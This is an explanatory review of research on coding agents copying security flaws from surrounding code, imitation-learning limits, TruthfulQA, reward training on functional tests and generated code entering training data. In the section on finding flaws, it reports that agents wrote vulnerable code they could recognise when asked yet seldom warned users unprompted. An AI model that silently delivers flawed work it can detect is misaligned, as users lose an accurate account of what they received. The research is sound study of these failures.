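Pearce and colleagues chose the code that Copilot saw, whereas a coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools) finds its own examples as it explores a repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of the existing code.

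The first set had 96 tasks, each asking the agent to write the server side of a web application. The tasks covered 24 applications, adapted from a successor to BaxBench, in four programming frameworks each. The agent worked either alone or beside up to five finished applications that could have the same kinds of weakness as the new one. Sun and colleagues had built a secure and an insecure version of each of these neighbouring applications and checked that both worked. The agent didn't need the neighbours for its task, and the prompt didn't mention them. An answer counted as a success if it passed the functional tests and withstood the attacks.

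The second set used real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the document interpreter Ghostscript. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where a programmer had once made a memory error, removed the code there, and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Each project had similar code elsewhere, and the team made two copies of the repository, one in which most or all of that similar code was secure and one in which it was insecure. An answer succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer crashed it.

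One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of the parent folder. Another file already did this for a different card. With shorter names and simpler error handling, its code was:

```
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_PATH - 2) return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
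```

The second line checks that there is room for two more bytes. Without it, a full path makes the program write past the end of the array. In the two runs that Sun and colleagues published in full, GPT-5.6 Sol found this file, noted that it did the same job, and copied the logic. In the secure repository it copied the check too, and the program survived the test. The program crashed in the other run because the insecure repository had no check to copy.

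Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both sets of tasks. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted only the C and C++ tasks. The table gives differences in success rate, in percentage points, for prompts that didn't mention security or existing code.

| Comparison | Average difference | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications: insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 | −2.1 to −4.5 |
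| Web applications: secure neighbours against none | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web applications: secure against insecure neighbours | 7.8 | up to 12.5 |
| C and C++: secure against insecure repository | 35.4 | 25.0 to 49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in both sets. Its success rate on the C and C++ tasks was 91% in the secure repositories and 42% in the insecure ones.

These projects were public, so the agents may have been trained on the original code. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering it in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download it in half of its runs but had no network access. Even so, the code in the repository changed what the agents wrote.

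### Why the gap was larger in C and C++

The 3.4-point and 35.4-point figures aren't directly comparable. The first measures the harm from insecure nearby code compared with no nearby code. The second combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code, because those tasks depended on the surrounding project and had no version without it. The combined figure for web applications is 7.8 points.

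Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how much the agents needed the existing code. An agent can write a web application from its specification without opening the neighbouring folders, but to fill a gap in FFmpeg, it has to learn how the surrounding code works. The quickest way is often to read a function that does something similar.

The scoring probably mattered as well. A web application failed if it didn't work or if it had any of several flaws, so copying one more flaw made no difference to an application that would have failed anyway. A C or C++ answer only had to compile and avoid one particular error. The researchers had also selected places with similar code to copy. Of the 1,507 errors in their starting collection, 804 had a fix within a single function, and only 253 of those had sufficiently similar code elsewhere. Such close matches are less common in ordinary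 programming, so the average effect there is likely to be smaller than 35 points.

### What prompting changed

Sun and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt, one of which was an instruction to follow the structure and style of the existing code. This instruction widened the gap between secure and insecure repositories in C and C++ for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points. For GLM 5.3, it also doubled the harm from insecure nearby code in the web tasks, from 4.5 points to 9.0.

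The other two additions were a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder to follow good security practice. Both narrowed the gap in C and C++, but it remained between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure repositories, so it could evidently write a safe answer to every task. It still succeeded only 68% of the time in the insecure repositories.

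In the web tasks, the warning about existing bugs removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbouring code also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow its style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, secure or not, rather than picking out the safe parts.

### Careless authors or copied patterns

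An agent might write a flaw because the existing code suggests a careless programmer, or because the agent copies a particular way of doing something. If it were imitating carelessness in general, any insecure code nearby should make its own code worse. Sun and colleagues tested this with nearby code whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application. The effects were small and inconsistent, even when they told the agents to follow the existing style. When they made the nearby code insecure in only one respect, the new code mainly gained flaws of the same kind.

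The agents therefore behaved more like a programmer following a project's existing practices than an imitator judging an author's general ability. Imitation training could also teach this behavior, because real projects tend to repeat their own patterns. But all five models had also gone through post-training, which may have rewarded them for matching existing code, and the experiment doesn't separate the two influences.

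### Finding a flaw after writing it

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the vulnerable code they had written in the insecure C and C++ repositories. They asked two questions, each in a separate continuation of the conversation. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The other question was why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed other code, and that other code had a similar flaw.

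The agents rarely warned about the flaw unprompted. After writing vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its final messages, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none.

A model's explanation of its earlier output is newly generated text, not a record of what caused that output. The explanation about following other code is believable mainly because changing the other code in the experiment changed the result. The 69.9% is good evidence that the models could often recognise the flaw, since a general warning or an unrelated bug didn't count. The team asked only about vulnerable answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models would have raised false alarms about sound code.

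A model can write flawed code even when it is able to recognise the flaw. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a participant who told Copilot that it was a security expert and asked for code to make an encrypted connection. The code accepted any certificate, which defeats much of the purpose of encryption. When the participant asked Copilot to check the code for security, it corrected the mistake.

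In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined a similar gap inside Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, including bad moves. They selected positions in which the model made a serious mistake at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. They then used simple classifiers to detect 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

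The team next retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The retraining taught this layer to make better choices, but the layer can use only the information the earlier layers pass to it, so much of what the model needed for a good move must have been present even when it was playing like a beginner. However, Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, while a coding agent gets no rating and has only the code in front of it. Jiao and colleagues also did not test coding models.

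### A study that found little effect

*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the more reassuring conclusion that models often reproduce vulnerabilities, but that seeing one does not significantly increase the rate. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, saw either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions from BigVul, a collection of vulnerable C and C++ code with its fixes, and then wrote a new version of each. The new code was vulnerable in 48.7% of cases after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a repaired one.

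All six models did worse after vulnerable examples, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 200 functions in each group, chance alone could easily shift a model's result by nearly 10 points. The study could have detected a 35-point gap, but it was too small to reliably detect an 8-point gap, the average in Sun and colleagues' web tasks.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. On average, 47.8 functions per model were flawed only after the vulnerable example, and 31.2 only after the repaired one. The net difference is 16.6 functions out of 200, or 8.3 percentage points, but the main results give 3.3.

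The task made the models less likely to repeat a flaw. The main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different field, without copying the example's logic. Many of the original flaws would not have applied to the new function, much like the unrelated weaknesses in neighbouring code in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The task can't be the whole explanation, because Wu, Li and colleagues report similar results with a prompt that asked for exactly the same coding patterns.

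How each study judged the output may explain more. Sun and colleagues attacked each program, while Wu, Li and colleagues asked a language model whether the new function had the weakness in question. In a separate test, the six models were poor at detecting vulnerabilities, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. A judge that was right 65% of the time about both flawed and sound code would mark 65% of the flawed functions as flawed, but also 35% of the sound ones, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as only 3. The study by Wu, Li and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against copying, and it provides little evidence about an agent that finds a close match for its task in the same repository.

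### Spreading without retraining

Once a project accepts flawed code from an agent, that code can serve as an example for the next task. In the web tasks, when agents were told to follow the existing style, five nearby examples of insecure code did more harm than one. Sun and colleagues warn that this could become a cycle in which each copied flaw makes the next more likely.

Flawed code often stays in a repository long enough to affect what a model writes later. Kadam describes a study by Liu and colleagues that traced problems in thousands of GitHub repositories to commits written by AI. A substantial share of the problems remained in the latest version, although most were signs of poor design rather than security flaws.

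A flaw can spread this way without any retraining, but it need not take over the whole repository. For a rough illustration, take GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates in C and C++, which are 9% beside secure code and 58% beside insecure code. Treat every failure as a flaw, and suppose each new function is influenced only by the one written just before it. If the first function is flawed, the chance of a flaw is 58% in the second, 37% in the third and 27% in the fourth, and it eventually settles at about 18%, twice the rate beside code that is always secure. The long-run rate could be higher if agents see several flawed examples at once, and lower if people review and repair the code. Sun and colleagues measured only a single step, so the rate in a real project is unknown.

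This route is also much faster than the one through training data. A flaw reaches a later model only after someone has crawled the repository, trained the model and released it, but an agent can copy the flaw on its next task. Switching to a newer model does not remove the flawed example, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also wrote less secure code in the insecure repositories. Repairing the existing code works immediately, because the next agent then has a secure example to copy.

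## Whether imitation limits reliability

Studies so far have found that models trained to write what programmers would have written repeat many human mistakes, but the studies don't show that they have to. It seems that such models should make mistakes about as often as programmers do, and there is a proof that an ideal imitator can't outperform the best of its sources. But the proof depends on assumptions that real systems often break, and breaking them can either make generated code more reliable or entrench a flaw.

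### Why an average can't beat the best expert

The proof comes from Zhang and colleagues. They suppose that k experts produced the training data, where an expert is anyone who contributed, however careless. Given an input x, such as a request for a program, expert i writes the output y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A randomly chosen expert answers each input, and a reward r(x, y) measures how good the answer is. With unlimited data and no limit on the functions it can represent, the model learns the average of the experts:

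f(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model samples from f at temperature 1, its expected reward R is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

By the paper's Proposition 1, if three programmers write a safe user lookup 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, a model that imitates them writes one 70% of the time, which is their average. The model is always less reliable than the best programmer unless all of them are equally reliable.

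The result assumes that all the experts answer the same inputs, that each is equally likely to have answered any given input, and that the model samples at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues say a model shows "transcendence" when it outperforms every expert in its data, and they looked for it by lowering the temperature.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability across the experts, as if they had voted. According to Proposition 2, if the winning answers earn more reward than the best expert does, the model beats that expert at every temperature below some threshold.

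In the simplest case, one expert knows the right answer but guesses at random half the time. With ten possible answers, the expert gives the right one 55% of the time (50% plus a tenth of the guesses) and each wrong one 5% of the time. A model that imitates the expert is also right 55% of the time at temperature 1, but at a temperature near zero it is always right because it picks the expert's most common answer. This would still work if the expert guessed nine times out of ten, because the right answer would have 19% and each wrong one 9%.

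Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of the game records. Each model was given only games between players below a certain rating, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

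At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures, they no longer outperformed the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In games played by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

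Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They counted the moves people made in common positions and found that variety decreased as the rating limit rose. But they compared only three datasets, and the count leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A simpler explanation could be that 1500 is about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board, since both successful models stopped near that rating.

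The experiment shows that imitation alone, with no reward for winning, can produce a stronger player than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Three ways to outperform the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. Denoising removes errors by vote. In selection, the model relies on whichever experts know a subject. In generalization, it combines facts that no single expert knew all of.

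They tested all three with invented facts that a model could not have learned earlier. Each simulated expert held some true beliefs and some false ones and wrote paragraphs about them. In the denoising test, every expert had only 20% of the facts right, and the false beliefs were random and independent. After training on the writing of 100 such experts, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and close to 20% at temperature 1.

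That result can happen when the experts' wrong answers are scattered. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 spread their answers over 40 wrong options, each wrong option gets about two votes, and the right answer wins easily with a fifth of the total.

Selection doesn't need a low temperature. It drops the assumption that all experts are equally likely to answer any input. Suppose a cryptographer writes safe encryption code 95% of the time and safe database code 20% of the time, and a database specialist has the opposite record. On an even mixture of tasks, each is right 57.5% of the time. If each writes 90% of the code in their own field, the average in either field is

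0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

A model that samples at temperature 1 would therefore be far more reliable than either of them. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over test inputs, r is an expert's expected reward on an input, and g is the probability that the expert was the one who wrote about it. In other words, people have to write more about the things they do better than others. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew a tenth of the facts or less, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

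Generalization, which required combining facts known to different experts, was harder. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a company's founder when one expert knew the founder and another knew the birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step before answering.

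A model could combine knowledge in this way to avoid the path traversal flaw, even if nearly every file server in its corpus had it. Some pages explain what `path.join` does, and others explain how attackers get around the browser's clean-up. But having this knowledge may not be enough, since Sun and colleagues' agents often wrote flaws that they could recognise when asked.

### When most of the votes are wrong

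Denoising depends on people making different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so voting may fail, as it did in Guo and colleagues' Java tests. Code poses a further problem because many files are copies of one another.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 user lookups, but suppose authors make them unsafe 30% of the time. If 1,000 people write them independently, the chance that most of them are unsafe is practically zero, and a model at a low temperature will write the safe version. If five people write the lookup and each version ends up in 200 files, most files are unsafe whenever at least three of the five got it wrong. The chance of that is

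10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

With a single original, the chance is 30%.

When a flaw appears in most demonstrations, a low temperature makes it more common in the model's output. The table covers cases where the flawed and sound versions differ at a single token. In the last row, programmers write the sound version in three different ways, each used in 20% of files.

| Examples in the corpus | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
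|---|---|---|---|
| 60% flawed, one sound version | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 40% flawed, three sound versions | 40% | 57% | 91% |

In the last row, most programmers got it right, but the flawed version is still the most common single choice, so it wins the vote. This could easily happen with copied code. Programmers who fix a path traversal may reject any `..`, compare the final path with the public folder, or use a package that does the check, while those who copied the flawed server all have much the same line. A model picks one token at a time and doesn't first add up all the safe approaches.

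It's also doubtful that selection helps much here. Experienced programmers usually serve files with an established package, so people who write a file server by hand may be mostly beginners or people following a tutorial. If so, the people who write most about the task are worse at it than those who write little, and the condition in Abreu and colleagues' theorem fails. Nobody seems to have measured this. But people who write cryptography and other specialised code may well be better than average.

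### False beliefs and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of shared mistakes, covers prose. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin et al. call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high probability in the training data. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, because it hadn't learned to multiply. That error wasn't imitative, since people don't commonly make that particular mistake.

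Better imitation should reduce arithmetic errors but increase imitative falsehoods, and the results seemed to confirm this. In one family of models, the smallest was truthful on 44% of questions and the largest on 27%. GPT-3 achieved the best result of any model, 58%, with the careful-professor prompt mentioned earlier, while a human participant scored 94%. The models answered at temperature zero, so sampling noise was not the cause. Lin and colleagues recommended training models on something other than imitation of web text, and named buggy code from models trained on GitHub as a similar problem.

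Several details weaken the comparison. The team selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding any it consistently got right, which is the same selection problem as in the Java bug collections. The human participant could use the internet, so the 94% is not the rate at which people write true things online. Answers such as "No comment" also counted as truthful, and small models gave many more uninformative answers than large ones. When only answers that are both true and informative count, GPT-3's score rises from 14% for the smallest version to 18% for the largest.

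However, two other results support the case for imitation. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. When the team changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the highest scores often came from the most capable models. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long superseded, as probably close to the human level. Models with only imitation training also seemed to improve with size, although they scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The paper concludes that post-training makes models substantially more truthful.

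The improvement in imitation-trained models is hard to reconcile with the original theory, which predicted that they would get worse. Larger models may be better at recognising that a quiz question calls for a careful answer. They may also have been trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021, or on the many pages that discuss them.

TruthfulQA scores have become less informative. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, and found that models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on the original version's shortcut. But in September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* reported that a classifier could pick the true answer in the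 new version 68.9% of the time from features such as length, hedging and negation, again without the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790, on which the classifier did little better than chance.

TruthfulQA is good evidence that imitation can pass on popular errors, but weaker evidence that it must keep doing so as models grow. It can't establish how well current models avoid these errors.

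### Errors over long tasks

A program takes thousands of tokens to write, and an agent may work on a repository for hours. Over tasks that long, even an imitator that rarely departs from its sources might be much less reliable than they are.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this in simulated driving and other games. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Imitation training of language models is a special case, with tokens as the actions. If the model departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met, and each step can cost at most 1, then over T steps

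cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The error can grow with the square of T, the number of steps, because the model can make a mistake at any step, with probability ε each time, and each mistake can lead to errors in up to T later steps. A car that drifts off the road is in a place where the expert never drove, so it has learned little from the demonstrations about how to get back.

A model that slips once in 1,000 steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task if each slip did no further harm. The bound allows up to 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one. Its formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for these numbers. Their remedy is to let the model act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations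 it reached, and add those answers to the training data. The number of extra mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, if the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps.

A long task doesn't have to be this bad. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth can disappear under the loss that language models already use, the negative logarithm of the probability. Their analysis looks at the whole recorded sequence instead of adding up separate steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, with a high probability of 1 − δ,

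shortfall of the model ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of models the training could choose from, and R is the largest total reward for a task. The bound doesn't include the length of the task. If the only reward is 1 for a program that works, R is 1 however long the program is. If every step earns its own reward, R and the bound both grow in proportion to the task's length, not its square.

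The guarantee is weaker when experts don't always act the same way, as with a crowd of programmers. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

The result also assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues met this assumption in their experiments by training a neural network as the expert and using the same design for the imitator. Lengthening the task did not noticeably increase the shortfall in walking or an Atari game, but it did when the task was to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this increase to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert.

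Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no available model matches the source exactly. They measured error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares probabilities for whole sequences. In some cases the best available model has an error of ε², but next-token training finds one with an error of roughly ε² times the sequence length, up to a maximum. Any training objective that sums a loss over tokens can have this problem. Other methods could in principle avoid it, but Rohatgi and colleagues give reasons to believe that no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely.

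Real language models are probably in this position, since no model reproduces every programmer's habits exactly. The theorems describe worst cases, though, so we can't tell from them how quickly a coding model's errors grow. An agent can also recover when the compiler or a test reports a mistake, such as a missing bracket, but a missing path check produces no error message.

All these bounds measure how much worse the model is than the people it imitates. They don't account for those people's own errors, which a perfect imitator would still reproduce.

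### Rewarding code that works

The most important objection to the supposed limit is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They can run the model's code and reward the model when the code passes tests. The reward depends on what the program does, so the model can earn it with code that few people in the corpus would have written. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a model trained this way, and Zhang and colleagues excluded training with human feedback from their analysis.

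Zhang and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning. It far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish, while their own imitation-trained models reached a rating of only about 1500.

Tests also help without further training. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 10% of attempts and most of its other attempts share one mistake. A vote among the attempts would choose the mistake. But if a reliable test picks out any program that works, the chance of finding a correct one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Such a test is an external check because its rule doesn't depend on the model that wrote the code.

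Some theory supports this too. Foster and colleagues constructed tasks in which the expert's behaviour is very hard to copy but good actions are easy to recognise from their value. A learner that tried actions and received scores for them needed only a few attempts, while one that imitated needed a great many demonstrations. Adding scores to the expert's recorded actions did not help, because the learner had to get feedback on situations it had reached itself. They call a closely related example "somewhat contrived", so the result shows that the advantage can exist, but not how large it is for code.

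The 2025 TruthfulQA results also suggest that post-training made models more truthful than imitation had. In 2026 tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, OpenAI's newer models wrote fewer programs that worked but were insecure. That study compared finished models, so it can't show whether rewards, better training data or something else caused the difference.

### Flaws that the tests don't check

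A reward can only discourage mistakes that affect it. Most tests of ordinary software check whether a program does its job. The vulnerable user lookup and the vulnerable file server both do their jobs, so they would pass such tests.

A common form of reinforcement learning increases the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If p₀(y) is the probability of program y after imitation training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

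p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Σ p₀(z) × exp(r(z)/β), with the sum over all programs z

Training multiplies the probabilities of two programs with the same reward by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose the reward is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 otherwise, β is 0.2, and 30% of the passing programs are initially unsafe. After training, 30% of the passing programs are still unsafe.

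| | After imitation training | After rewarding passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is safe | 28% | 69.3% |
| Works but is unsafe | 12% | 29.7% |
| Does not work | 60% | 1.0% |

The model has become much better at programming, but 30% of its working programs are still unsafe. Because many more of its programs work, it also writes more than twice as many insecure programs that someone might put into use. Choosing among several attempts with the same tests would also leave that share at 30%.

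Actual training won't follow this formula exactly. With a weak penalty, the model might settle on one way of writing the lookup, and a reward that scores both ways equally doesn't steer it toward the safe one. The unsafe share could also rise if the safe version were harder to get working.

On the other hand, ordinary tests sometimes catch a security flaw by accident. If a test looks up a user called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early in the pasted query, and the database reports an error. The version with a placeholder passes. A model trained with many such tests might learn to avoid SQL injection even if no one mentioned security. Ordinary tests are less likely to catch the path traversal, because ordinary visitors don't ask for files outside the public folder.

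This may partly explain why current models avoided SQL injection far more often than log injection in Veracode's tests. An ordinary test is unlikely to put a line break in a user name and then inspect the log. But Veracode didn't examine how the models were trained, and log injection is also harder to avoid.

The agents tested by Wu, Ge and colleagues in 2026 come closest to the pattern in the table, since most of the working programs they wrote failed a security test. The tasks were riskier than everyday work, but the result shows that agents can pass functional tests at a high rate and still often produce the kinds of flaw that models inherit.

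Google's models fit this explanation less well, because the share of their working programs that were insecure fell by a third between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the newer model had started from the same habits and learned only from tests that ignored security, that share should have stayed about the same. Something in its training must have favoured safer code. This could have been different data, tests that caught some flaws by accident, or deliberate security training, in which the results of attacks on the program can count towards the reward.

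## What happens when generated code returns to training data

A flaw that gets through post-training and review can reach later models, because programmers publish generated code and crawlers collect it. Whether errors then build up from one model to the next depends mainly on the share of training code that earlier models wrote and on how flawed that code is compared with the code those models learned from.

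### How to recognise generated code

A line of code does not show who wrote it, so researchers who want to count generated code train a detector or look for labels that coding tools leave in a project's history.

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues built a detector for AI-generated Python functions. Most of their human-written examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a function from the description. On new examples, the detector scored a generated function higher than a human-written one about 96% of the time.

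The team then applied it to 31 million functions on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors published in December 2024. The estimates for other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China. Among US developers, people new to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28%.

Detectors can go out of date as models change. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that the share of code its detectors flagged in active repositories fell between 2021 and 2025, though it describes this kind of analysis as a proxy. Since all the other evidence points to rapid growth in generated code, the detectors may have been worse at recognising the output of newer models.

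Labels are more reliable but miss much of the generated code. An agent may commit code from its own account or name itself as co-author in the commit message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a search for such traces in World of Code. The search found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code up to autumn 2025, only 3.3% of which could have been found by searching for its account alone. Some tools leave almost no trace in commits. In the 2024 data, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had a trace of it.

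### How much of the new code is generated

Commits labelled as AI-assisted are still a small minority in the most widely used software. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that their share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 across 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages. In the open repositories of AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026. Both figures are minimums. The share of lines is probably higher than the share of commits, because *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-assisted commits are larger than those by people alone.

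GitHub's own figures are much higher. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. But a pull request is only a proposal, and projects may accept a smaller or larger share of agents' pull requests than of people's.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google's engineers had to approve the code. Most of it stays in private repositories, where public crawlers can't collect it, so the figure is a poor guide to what later models will learn from.

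None of these percentages is the generated share of a training corpus, which also contains many years of older code. If code from the past year made up a fifth of a corpus and models had written 40% of that code, 8% of the corpus would be generated. Like the base rate of a flaw, this share can be very different for a particular task. Almost all the examples for a library released last year would be recent, so models could have written many of them.

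### Flaws in AI commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which Kadam's review mentioned, followed problems in 302,579 labelled AI-written commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran code analysers on the changed files before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the commit only if the warning was new and pointed to a line that the commit had changed.

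About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% affected maintainability, 6.0% correctness and 4.7% security. When the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, about 86% were real.

The most common security warning, with 8,677 of 22,687, was for path traversal through `path.join` or a similar function, the same construction as in the file server from 2010. Many of these lines may be harmless, because the warning doesn't mean that a visitor can control the path. But the warnings do show that coding tools still put this construction into well-known public projects, where crawlers can find it.

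The AI commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, and a growing project tends to gain problems whoever writes the code. The security ratio therefore can't show that models write less secure code than people do.

In the latest versions of the repositories, 22.7% of the problems remained. The share did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% for older ones. Some of the problems that disappeared may never have been repaired. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch, including ones that the owners may have abandoned, and a problem on an abandoned branch would count as removed.

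### Survival after merging

To find out whether projects discard generated code faster than human code, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests. They compared agents with people in the same 215 projects. By the end of 2025, these shares of the lines had changed, with every pull request counted equally:

| Author of the pull request | Lines changed or deleted |
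|---|---|
| People | 34.5% |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24.1% |
| Devin, a more autonomous agent | 38.0% |

Agents' lines of code were about 17% less likely than human lines to change at any given time, after adjusting for differences between projects. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bug fixes made up a similar share of later changes to both, 35.6% for agents' lines and 32.5% for human lines.

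Code can last because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since it was written. Either way, a crawler arriving months later is at least as likely to find an agent's code as a person's.

### Duplicates that filters miss

Agents also seem to rewrite functions that a project already has. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a project for building agents. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflects what the function does, then compared every new function with all the existing ones. They scored each pull request by the similarity of its closest match. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

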